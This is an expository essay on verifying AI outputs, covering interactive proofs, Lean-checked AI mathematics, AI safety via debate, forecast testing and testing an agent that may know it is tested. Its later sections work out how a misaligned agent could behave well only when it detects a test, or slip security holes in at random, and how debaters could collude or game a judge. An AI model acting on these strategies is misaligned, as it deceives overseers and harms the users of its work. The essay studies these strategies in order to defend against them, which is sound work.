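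The verifier also has to stick to its rule. If it lets a rejected prover try again with new random numbers, the prover in the example above has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the verifier instead requires the prover to pass ten separate runs, the chance falls to about 5 in a billion.

The honest prover also has extra work to do, sometimes an enormous amount. With 100 variables, it may have to add up 2⁹⁹ values to write its first message. Real provers can't do that, so researchers have developed "doubly-efficient" proofs, in which the prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier is faster still.

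Finally, the claim has to be precise enough to calculate with. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider claims that depend on human judgement, such as claims about a long contract written by a language model. They treat the human as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings the verifier can't examine. Sum-check requires writing the whole computation as a polynomial, which isn't generally possible with an oracle, so the proof of IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over.

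No clever protocol can fix this for every claim. Chen and colleagues cite a theorem by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that rules out efficient single-prover proofs for some computations with an oracle. If the result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, the verifier may have to check them all. (Debate avoids the problem by adding a rival prover.)

Chen and colleagues show that one prover is enough if the computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers are wrong. The verifier can then check a random sample of the answers. For instance, 300 checks will catch a prover who has falsified at least 1% of the answers 95% of the time. Chen and colleagues argue that a conclusion based on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, since people make mistakes, and that taking the majority answer from several people can help make it so.

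Contracts are an awkward example, though, because a single bad clause can ruin one. If one passage out of 10,000 is bad, 300 random checks will find it only 3% of the time. Asking more people doesn't help if they all misread the same clause. Even a perfect proof of this kind only establishes what people would say if asked about every passage, so if the prover can write bad passages that fool people, the verifier will correctly conclude that people would approve them.

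### Verifiers that learn their rule

For most questions people ask AI systems, nobody has written down a sound rule for checking the answers. Researchers have therefore tried to train a verifier against provers that try to fool it. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), they have mainly used these prover-verifier games to make a model's outputs easier for a weaker model to check. Anil and colleagues (2022) studied when an equilibrium of such a game is also a valid proof system, as did Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) in their work on "neural interactive proofs."

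*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a training game to avoid the "legibility tax", the accuracy that a model loses when it learns to write solutions that others can check. The game leaves the solver unchanged and trains a "faithful translator" to turn the solver's solution into a checkable proof. A "sneaky translator", which knows the correct answer, learns to argue for a wrong one, and the verifier learns to tell the two translators' proofs apart. In the main theorem, the verifier commits to its strategy first, and the game's equilibria are exactly the cases in which the faithful translator represents the solution correctly and the proofs are complete and sound.

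But training may not reach such an equilibrium. A verifier that has beaten every sneaky translator so far may still lose to a better one. Suppose it wrongly accepts one false argument in a thousand. A prover with a copy of the verifier can try 5,000 false arguments in private, and if the verifier's mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one is more than 99%. Testing arguments in advance doesn't help a prover in sum-check, because the verifier draws new random numbers for the real test.

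*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* separates guarantees that limit false acceptance for every prover from those that limit only the average error over a set of tasks. The "self-proving models" of Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum (2024) offer the first, stronger kind, because they are trained to prove their answers to a conventional verifier that is sound against every prover. Only completeness depends on training, so a badly trained model fails to convince the verifier of some true answers but can't easily convince it of false ones. Chen and colleagues point out that this approach covers only computations that already have an interactive proof.

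Using an ordinary language model as the verifier gives up the formal guarantee. *Trust but Verify* (2026) adopts Zhang and Sedoc's earlier requirement that an effective verifier confirm valid answers and find errors before it stops challenging the prover. An off-the-shelf language model may not meet this requirement, so the study only measures whether the verifier's verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. The verdicts separated them well on graduate-level chemistry and physics questions, where the verifier had enough knowledge to keep challenging the prover over many rounds. This result is useful, but it offers the least reassurance about the questions that matter most here, where the prover has far more knowledge than the verifier.

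### Machine-checked mathematics

In mathematics, a verifier can often do without random challenges because it can read the entire proof. In the programming language Lean, for example, a computer checks every step of an argument. The checker has no mathematical insight, and it applies the same rules whether the author is a student or an AI system that no human can follow. A proof that passes establishes the theorem, provided that Lean works correctly and the author hasn't added assumptions or used the "sorry" keyword to skip a step.

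On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof.

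OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that a sign error had invalidated the argument in one and affected the other two, and that OpenAI also revised 14 more. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious. He was worried about the results without Lean proofs.

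The number of attempts also matters more without a formal proof checker. A human referee who misses one flawed proof in a hundred will accept about ten if the model submits a thousand flawed proofs, while a sound checker will accept none, however many the model submits. The extra work of formalising a proof can be modest. For the Navier-Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down, OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to find a solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it.

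A person still has to make sure that Lean has checked the right claim. When OpenAI published ten earlier results in the summer of 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a mathematician must confirm that each formal statement matches the open problem. That October, OpenAI announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense, and presented this as part of another famous prize problem. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the mathematical physicist Peter Woit argues that the Lean code proves a weak form of existence that the official description of the problem explicitly excludes. If he is right, OpenAI's claim was misleading even though Lean checked the proof correctly.

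The Lean code also may not match the argument that people read. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, because at x = 0 the original expression is 1 and the factored one is −1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the chatbot found the correct factors and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the result might have concluded that the original argument was sound.

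Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier-Stokes work, though they don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In one lemma, the paper needs four extra derivatives to control a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Elsewhere, the paper and the Lean code use different arguments to reach different bounds. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore rely on the code, but a mathematician who wants to build on a lemma in the paper still has to check it.

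## A weak judge between two strong debaters

A proof checker such as Lean can only check claims written in its own formal language. Many other claims depend on human judgement, and a person who can't check them alone may do better by setting two experts against each other. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, turned this idea into a game for training AI systems:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, see a question and each state an answer.
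2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A less capable judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
4. One debater's win is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum.

The method assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the question is where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge follows this one line of argument and never sees the thousands of others that might be relevant.

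### Narrowing a dispute to one claim

Counting prime numbers shows how a debate can settle a question too large for the judge. Suppose Alice claims that there are 7 primes from 0 to 15, when there are 6 (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). She has to split her total between the two halves of the range. Bob points to the half he says is wrong, and Alice splits the count for that half in the same way.

| Disputed range | True count | Alice's claim | How she splits it |
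|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 6 | 7 | 4 in 0–7, 3 in 8–15 |
| 8–15 | 2 | 3 | 1 in 8–11, 2 in 12–15 |
| 12–15 | 1 | 2 | 1 in 12–13, 1 in 14–15 |
| 14–15 | 0 | 1 | 0 for 14, 1 for 15 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | |

Alice is now defending the claim that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and gives Bob the win. In total, the judge has done only four additions and one division. If Alice had told the truth at every step, Bob could only have led the judge to a true claim.

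As in sum-check, a debater who claims a false total must always defend a false part. But the judge needs no random numbers here, because Bob knows where the lie is. A judge who picked halves at random would have found it only one time in 16. For the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰, a debate takes 100 rounds, while random picks would almost never find a single lie.

Irving and colleagues prove that for every question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal play leads to the right answer. A single prover can also prove the answers to these questions to a verifier who asks random questions. For example, a program may use little memory but run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. Alice states what the memory holds halfway through, Bob says which half of the run contains an error, and they repeat this on that half. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can carry out. By Zermelo's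 theorem, one side can force a win in this finite game, and the judge's rule ensures that it is the side with the true answer.

### What holds the debaters to the truth

This result depends on several conditions:

- The debaters are evenly matched, so that neither can tell a lie that the other can't answer.
- Their payoffs are strictly opposed.
- The judge is right about the final claim and decides by the rule.
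- If an argument is false, the honest debater can find out where.

The judge decides only one claim, so errors don't add up over a long debate. However, the liar chooses where to put the lie. In a debate about the primes up to 100, Alice would do better to claim that 91 is prime than that 15 is, because 91 looks prime even though it is 7 × 13. A judge who is right about 99 claims in 100 can therefore decide every debate wrongly if the liar knows which claim the judge gets wrong.

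Following the rule can also feel unnatural. If Bob makes two points and Alice refutes the weaker one, Alice should win even if the other point still sounds good. If Alice abandons Alaska halfway through and proposes Hawaii, she should lose, even if Hawaii is the best choice. A judge who won't enforce these rules has to examine every argument either side raises, so the debate is no longer short.

### A flaw that nobody can find

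In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates about physics questions in which both the debaters and the judges were people. They found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, an AI debater might make a vague statement and reinterpret it later. Its opponent can then question a saved copy of that debater, which doesn't know how the debate has gone since.

They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither knows which step is wrong. For example, a quick test shows that the 617-digit number RSA-2048 isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She picks a number X and says that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it, apart from 1 and itself. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false. If he could always tell which, he could find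 a factor with about 2,000 such answers, but nobody knows how to factor RSA-2048 in a reasonable time.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this argument would fool a judge for long, since Bob could explain that testing for primes is much easier than factoring. The physics arguments contained no such clue. In their recipe, a dishonest debater starts with any answer, true or false, and picks a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim supports the answer, then repeats the process. After enough rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has a large stock of false claims to build on.

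An honest argument can look the same to the judge as a dishonest one. Suppose a true argument and a false one each have 1,000 steps, and the false one has a single flaw. If the judge checks one step at random, the step will always hold in the true argument and will hold 999 times in 1,000 in the false one. The critic can say of either argument that it probably contains a wrong step. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a final claim to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

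This problem doesn't arise in the PSPACE theorem because the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power, so Bob would factor the number. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters' computing power is limited, the judge can trust little more than arguments the debaters could check in full. This leaves out many answers that an expert has good reason to believe. A physicist may be rightly 90% sure of something from long experience, without being able to write an argument a layperson could check step by step.

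### Writing out the whole argument

One solution is to require Alice to write out every step of her argument. In the simplest protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), Bob then names a step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob can find any flaw because he can check each step in turn.

For an argument of T steps, the honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the argument is. A long contract could therefore need no more human checking than a short one, provided the debaters can predict what people would say about each clause.

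People don't always agree, so in another version Alice states what share of people would give a certain answer. In a review of studies on caffeine and learning, for example, she might say that three quarters of raters would find a flaw in one study. If Bob objects, raters look at that study and the judge compares the result with her figure. This version assumes that small changes in people's answers change the conclusion only a limited amount. If every answer's probability shifts by at most δ, the conclusion's probability must shift by less than K × δ for some number K.

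The number of judgements then grows with K² but not with the length of the argument. Even with K = 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million samples of human judgement on the disputed step. That figure comes from a general proof, and a practical version could probably use far fewer. The method also covers only arguments short enough for an AI system to write out in a form that people could check, whereas debate's power in theory came from the hope of judging longer ones.

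### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) goes back to short debates but gives Bob an easier task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim for the next round and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction of his error, she gains in proportion to its size. If she is wrong, she loses. A human's answer settles the last round.

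Suppose one of Alice's ten sub-claims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she uses the same trick in the next round, his error shrinks to about 1 point. Hiding the flaw from Bob doesn't help Alice, because she can't find it either.

By the theorem, an honest Alice can secure a positive average payoff against any Bob, however powerful, if she knows whether her sub-claims are true and her argument is stable. For any fixed strategy of a dishonest Alice, some Bob can keep her average payoff low, whether or not her argument is stable. He needs only moderately more computing power than she has if there are few sub-claims. The bound on his work includes a factor of 2³ᑫ for q sub-claims in a round, which is 64 for two sub-claims and about a billion for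 ten.

Stability means that small errors in the sub-claims can't easily change the conclusion. If each sub-claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion may be wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. A smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 papers do, ρ is about 4. If only 50 do, ρ is 50, because losing any one of them reverses the result. If the claim needs the support of all 99, ρ is 99. (The July 2026 version of the work corrects an error in the original theorem, which had defined stability differently.)

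Honest players can lose under this protocol, since Bob can defeat a true but unstable argument by doubting many of its parts. The overseer then misses a correct answer but isn't misled by a false one. The conditions for a reliable result are also strict. With five levels of sub-claims and ρ = 4, the theorem on training guarantees correct answers to more than 95% of questions only if Alice's knowledge and the stability of her arguments each fail on no more than about two questions in a million.

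*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice says which sub-claims are true. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, which wins him the debate, or picks a sub-claim to continue with. Suppose Alice says that 66 of the 99 papers support her, when fewer than half do. At least 17 of the 66 then don't support her, so Bob has about a one-in-four chance of picking one of those at random.

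If the debate goes three levels deep, with the same odds at each level, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in each run. About 190 independent runs give him a 95% chance of catching at least one. The full tree, by comparison, has nearly a million claims (99³) at the bottom. The earlier protocol's bound on Bob's work would be useless with 99 sub-claims.

This protocol also enforces honesty more strongly. The 2025 guarantee is an average over many questions, and it requires Bob to adapt to a strategy Alice has already fixed. In the new protocol, the honest player wins on each question whatever the other side does, except for a small chance that all of Bob's samples miss.

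Even so, an honest chain of reasoning can lose in the same way as an obfuscated argument. If Alice claims that a number has no factor in any of 1,000 intervals, ρ is 1,000, and Bob wins by objecting. An honest Alice also loses if her only argument is a chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold. She could repeatedly split the chain in half, which gives a ρ of only 2 at each level, but ten levels then require about 2¹⁰ runs, roughly one per step. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Debate therefore works better for conclusions supported by many independent pieces of evidence than for those that depend on every step in a chain.

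### Collusion

Two debaters might agree not to expose each other's lies, especially if they are copies of the same AI system. But in a single debate their payoffs are opposed, so neither has a reason to make this agreement. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0. If Alice lies, Bob gets 1 by exposing the lie and 0 by staying silent, and Alice can't compensate him with points from the same game.

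Unlike players in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the debaters would gain nothing by cooperating with each other. If they agreed to take turns winning with lies over many debates, each would win half of them, but in a symmetric game each can already average ½ without the other's help. A debater who broke the pact would gain a win immediately, and no later punishment could push its average below ½.

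This reply fails if the debaters care about something besides winning, because zero-sum payoffs protect the judge only if the debaters' real interests are also opposed. Suppose each debater also gains 2 if the judge accepts a certain false answer. Bob then gets 2 by staying silent and 1 by exposing the lie, so he stays silent. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters when they appear honest, because two consistent liars could then both collect the reward. They also mention that a very capable debater might break into the software that runs the debate and make both sides win forever.

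### Unequal skill

Another objection is that the better debater may win whichever side it takes. The usual reply is to use the same AI model for both roles. If speaking order matters, the debaters can speak at the same time or hold a second debate with the order reversed. Doubly-efficient debate does not need equally able debaters, because the honest side wins against a liar of any ability as long as it can check the written argument.

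Using the same model for both debaters doesn't make their roles equally hard, however. Persuading a particular judge that a solution contains a mistake may be easier than persuading the judge that it contains none. The capability gap between the judge and the debaters also matters, as in the oversight scaling study by Engels and colleagues.

### When the judge lacks information

The first debate experiment by Irving and colleagues used pictures of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole picture, and one had to argue for the wrong digit. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a small neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9% of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

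These figures apply when the liar had to name a false digit at the start. When the liar could wait, the judge's accuracy with six pixels fell to 74.4%. The liar also couldn't fake a pixel, so everything the judge saw was true. Debates about a text the judge hasn't read work similarly if the judge can verify quotations.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) review later studies in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Such studies usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. Khan and co-authors found in 2024 that debate helped judges who couldn't see the passage under discussion. The same year, Zachary Kenton and co-authors tested weaker models as judges on mathematics, programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate's advantage over a single adviser was smaller there, and it didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.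 Some of the earlier gains may therefore have come from the debaters finding evidence for the judge, with little improvement in the judge's reasoning.

Even true evidence can mislead a judge if a debater presents it skilfully. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story they hadn't read. The debaters were language models that had to stick to the facts of the story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or repeated emphasis on early information. These tricks moved verdicts toward that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect.

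Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that swayed at least one of six language-model judges, so a trick chosen at random would probably sway judges less. But a debater trained to win would also keep the tricks that work. Only one side used a trick in each debate, so it is unclear how much of the effect an opponent could cancel by pointing out the trick or using one too.

### When the judge lacks ability

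In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who lacked expertise, without giving the debaters a hidden source. Across five experiments, they collected 507 human judgements on little-known scientific and technological developments. People first chose between a true and a false statement, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

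With debate, the judge's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser, who argued for the false statement half of the time, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance. Debate clearly helped, but a debater defending the false statement still won about 42% of the time. A judge this unreliable doesn't meet the condition that the judge gets the last claim right.

Groups did somewhat better. Accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3% when several people judged independently and their votes were weighted by confidence. Language models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that fall could be due to chance. Adding more model judges didn't significantly help. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong,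 so the judges' errors may not cancel out.

Experiments by Elasky and colleagues help explain why results differ between judges. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a critic, a second copy of the same model, could agree or disagree. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The last column shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with a single adviser. The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

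| Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change with debate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, the critic was no better at this, and the judge tended to summarise the disagreement without checking it. The gap in solving ability doesn't predict these results, since it is nearly the same in the first and fourth rows but debate helped only in the first. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, and the gain in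 the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Still, an overseer with some solved examples could check for both conditions before relying on a critic.

These debaters hadn't learned to exploit their judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without debate, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When they also trained the same model as a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without debate.

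At first, however, the critic won almost every debate by writing long criticisms, which the judge favoured. Kenton and colleagues had to limit the criticisms to 150 words or fewer, which may also have prevented the critic from explaining subtle mistakes. With an even weaker judge, the model learned to exploit the judge sooner, but an extra round in which the model answered the criticism offset this. In a similar experiment by Wells and co-authors, also from 2026, the model's accuracy rose but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both teams could compare the verdicts with known answers. An overseer without those answers would still notice a critic that wins almost every debate, but could easily miss one that wins slightly too often.

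## Testing an agent that may know it is being tested

A judge often has to settle a debate before anyone knows the right answer, whereas someone testing a weather forecaster can wait and see whether it rains. Suppose the forecaster announces a chance of rain every day. The forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a forecast of 70%, on about 20% of the days with a forecast of 20%, and so on for every forecast used. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that even a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can be calibrated, whatever the weather does. As Hart (2022) recounts in *Calibrated Forecasts*, journals repeatedly rejected their paper because the result "cannot be true", and it took seven years to appear in print.

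### How to pass in ignorance

Some tests are so weak that they take no cunning to pass. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) starts with a test that compares the average forecast with the share of rainy days. A bluffer can pass by saying 50% on the first day, then 100% whenever the forecasts so far add up to less than the number of rainy days, and 0% whenever they add up to more. The two totals never differ by more than half a day, so after 100 days the average forecast is within half a percentage point of the actual share of rainy days.

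This trick fails the calibration test, because it may well rain on days with a forecast of 0%. In fact, every predictable method can fail. If it happens to rain whenever the forecast is 50% or less and stay dry otherwise, every forecast is off by at least 50 points. The bluffer therefore has to randomise, as in matching pennies. Hart's proof that some way of randomising works uses the minimax theorem:

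1. Imagine a game between the forecaster and a rainmaker, who chooses the weather to spoil the forecaster's record. The game lasts a fixed number of days, and the forecaster may use only ten forecasts (5%, 15% and so on up to 95%).
2. If the forecaster knew the rainmaker's strategy, including any probabilities in it, forecasting would be easy. The forecaster would announce the true chance of rain each day, rounded to the nearest allowed forecast, and would be nearly calibrated after enough days.
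3. So the forecaster has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster then also has a single mixed strategy that does equally well against all of them.

The forecaster can use the strategy in step 3 without knowing anything about the rainmaker or the weather. Hart shows that 1,000 days are enough to reduce the expected calibration error to 10 percentage points. The bound grows with the cube of the precision, so reducing the error to one point could take a million days, or about 2,700 years.

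*The reproducible properties of correct forecasts* (Sandroni, 2003) extends the result beyond calibration to any test that ends after a finite number of days and that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will pass at least 95% of the time. The same minimax argument gives an ignorant forecaster a way to pass such a test at least 95% of the time, on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. Eran Shmaya later proved that even an infinitely long record doesn't help the tester, for practically any test that anyone could define.

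Fines don't separate experts from bluffers either. Suppose the tester pays for forecasts but charges $1,000 if the forecaster fails. A true expert who fails 5% of the time needs a fee of at least $50 to take part. Olszewski and Sandroni's version of the theorem implies that a bluffer can keep the expected fine as close to $50 as they like, so any fee above $50 attracts both. Doubling the fine doubles the fee each requires.

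The bluffer does have to know the test, but a tester who picks one of several tests at random gains nothing if the bluffer knows the odds. In matching pennies, by contrast, a player can safely reveal the odds of playing each side as long as the actual choice stays hidden. But Olszewski and Sandroni also show that no single way of bluffing works against all such random tests, so a tester who can keep the whole method secret still has an advantage.

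### Three better tests

One remedy is to ask the forecaster for a full theory at the start, rather than only a daily number. An expert who claims to understand the weather completely could provide one, including predictions such as "if it rains tomorrow, it will rain the day after as well". The tester can then use predictions about days that haven't come yet, or about weather that never occurs. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, construct a test that true experts usually pass and that no bluffer can be confident of passing. A tester who has the forecaster's program could get these predictions by running it, much as players with readable programs can check each other's commitments. However, many honest experts have no full theory. Fortnow and Vohra (2006), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, also object that the known tests of this kind are computationally infeasible.

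Comparing two experts is more practical. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test can identify which of two experts is informed, within a fixed time and using only the observed record. One way is to check whose forecasts gave the actual weather a higher probability. Suppose the true chance of rain is 80% every day. The informed expert says 80%, the bluffer says 50%, and it rains on 24 days out of 30. The record is then about 325 times as likely under the informed expert's forecasts. The bluffer can't beat this comparison by randomising, because a false forecast has at most a 1% chance of ever giving the record 100 times the probability that the true forecast gives it.

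Al-Najjar and Weinstein trace the difference to what the tester can see. Suppose a coin toss each morning decides whether the chance of rain will be 80% or 20%. To anyone who doesn't see the coin, the chance is 50% every day, so the tester can't use the weather record to show that a bluffer who always says 50% is wrong. If an informed rival says 80% on some days and 20% on others, the tester can see that the bluffer knows less.

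If both experts are bluffing, comparing them may only identify the luckier one. *On Comparison Of Experts* (2017) describes a stricter test by Feinberg and Stewart, who check each expert's calibration separately for each combination of forecasts. For example, when one expert forecasts an 80% chance of rain and the other forecasts 50%, the share of those days with rain can't match both numbers, so at least one expert will fail if there are enough such days.

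The third remedy relies on limits to the bluffer's computing power. Fortnow and Vohra treat the sequence of wet and dry days as encoding a large number followed by its prime factors. The tester fails a forecaster only if the factors are correct and the forecaster, having seen the number, gave them a very low probability. A true expert rarely fails, because events with a low true probability rarely happen. But a bluffer who could pass on every sequence could also factor large numbers, since the forecasts would have to put a reasonable probability on the right factors. The tester only has to multiply the factors and check that they are prime, which is easy.

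In a harder version, the bluffer would have to play the prover in an interactive proof, and so solve every problem in PSPACE. In *Can theories be tested?*, Chung, Lui and Pass borrow the terms completeness and soundness from such proofs. By Sandroni's theorem, a complete test can't be sound against a forecaster with unlimited computing power.

Fortnow and Vohra's tests show that guaranteeing a bluffer passes can require enormous computing power. But the tests would be useless for evaluating weather forecasters, because everyone passes unless the sequence of outcomes spells out the factors of a number, which real weather almost never does. Ordinary calibration tests, by contrast, can be passed by fast algorithms.

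### Guessing which cases are tests

Unlike the forecaster, who knows that every day counts, an agent that is tested only some of the time can pass more easily by behaving well only when it thinks it is being tested. The diesel cars that Volkswagen sold before its emissions scandal did this, using software that detected an emissions test and temporarily switched to a cleaner mode.

Suppose that 30% of an agent's cases are tests, and that misbehaving is worthwhile only if the chance of a test is below 10%, as with the gains and penalties used earlier for random inspections. Without any cue, the agent behaves, because the chance of a test is 30%. Now suppose it has a cue that correctly identifies 90% of tests and 90% of real cases. Of 100 cases, 3 of the 30 tests and 63 of the 70 real cases will look real. The chance that a case that looks real is a test is therefore 3/66, or about 4.5%. This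 is below 10%, so the agent misbehaves in every case that looks real, which includes 90% of the real ones.

The cue doesn't have to be that good. If it is right with probability a, a case that looks real is a test with probability

0.3(1 − a) / [0.3(1 − a) + 0.7a],

which falls below 10% once a exceeds about 79%. More tests make the agent harder to tempt:

| Share of cases that are tests | Cue accuracy above which the agent misbehaves |
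|---|---|
| 15% | 61% |
| 30% | 79% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 80% | 97% |

To make 80% of cases tests, the tester has to stage four tests for every real case. A heavier penalty also helps. Suppose it were heavy enough that the agent gained by misbehaving only when the chance of a test was below 1%. If 30% of cases were tests, as before, the agent's cue for telling tests from real cases would have to be right about 98% of the time before misbehaving was worthwhile.

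These figures assume that the cue is equally reliable in both directions, but an agent can evade testing with a cue that is reliable in only one. If 1% of real cases contain something that no test does, the agent can misbehave in just those cases at no risk. It would behave well in every test, and the tester would learn nothing from the results.

### An agent that can't remember its tests

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, ask what a company learns when an AI coding assistant passes 1,000 tests. The company initially sees a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would prefer to write code with security holes once it is in use. The company will release the assistant only if the tests reveal no holes, and customers will then use it 10,000 times.

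If a misaligned assistant wrote a hole in 1% of tasks whether or not it was being tested, 1,000 clean tests would reduce the chance of misalignment from 50% to less than 1 in 20,000. If it recognised every test and behaved well, clean results would leave the chance at 50%.

The third possibility is that the assistant can't tell tests from real use and doesn't remember earlier tasks, so it doesn't know whether it has already passed. Game theorists call this imperfect recall. If the assistant never writes a hole, it gains nothing from its release, and if it always does, the company catches it in the first test. Its best strategy is to write one at random in about 1 out of 1,000 tasks. It then has a 37% chance of passing, after which it leaves an average of ten holes in its customers' code. A clean record lowers the company's estimate from 50% to about 27%, a much smaller drop than in the first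 calculation.

Running more tests wouldn't catch a misaligned assistant more often. With 10,000 tests, it would write a hole in about 1 task in 10,000, and its chance of passing would still be 37%. But the average number of holes after release would fall from ten to one.

The assistant in this example cares only about the holes. If it also gained something from ordinary work, Kovařík and colleagues' formula would give the company a much better result. Suppose the assistant values a secure piece of code even a thousandth as much as an insecure one. Its best strategy is then to write secure code every time, because it would lose 10,000 future tasks by leaving one hole in a test. The company has then enforced good behaviour through incentives, without having to find out whether the assistant is misaligned.

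Imperfect recall gives a weaker tester an unusual advantage by taking memory away from the stronger player. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) explains that a single forgetful player can model a team whose members know different things, and is also a natural model of many copies of an AI system. But calculating what such a player will do can be very hard, even in two-player zero-sum games where the other player forgets nothing (*Imperfect-Recall Games*, 2024). *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) considers agents that can't tell a good enough simulation from reality, and connects their situation with repeated games. In both, what an agent does now can affect how others treat it later.

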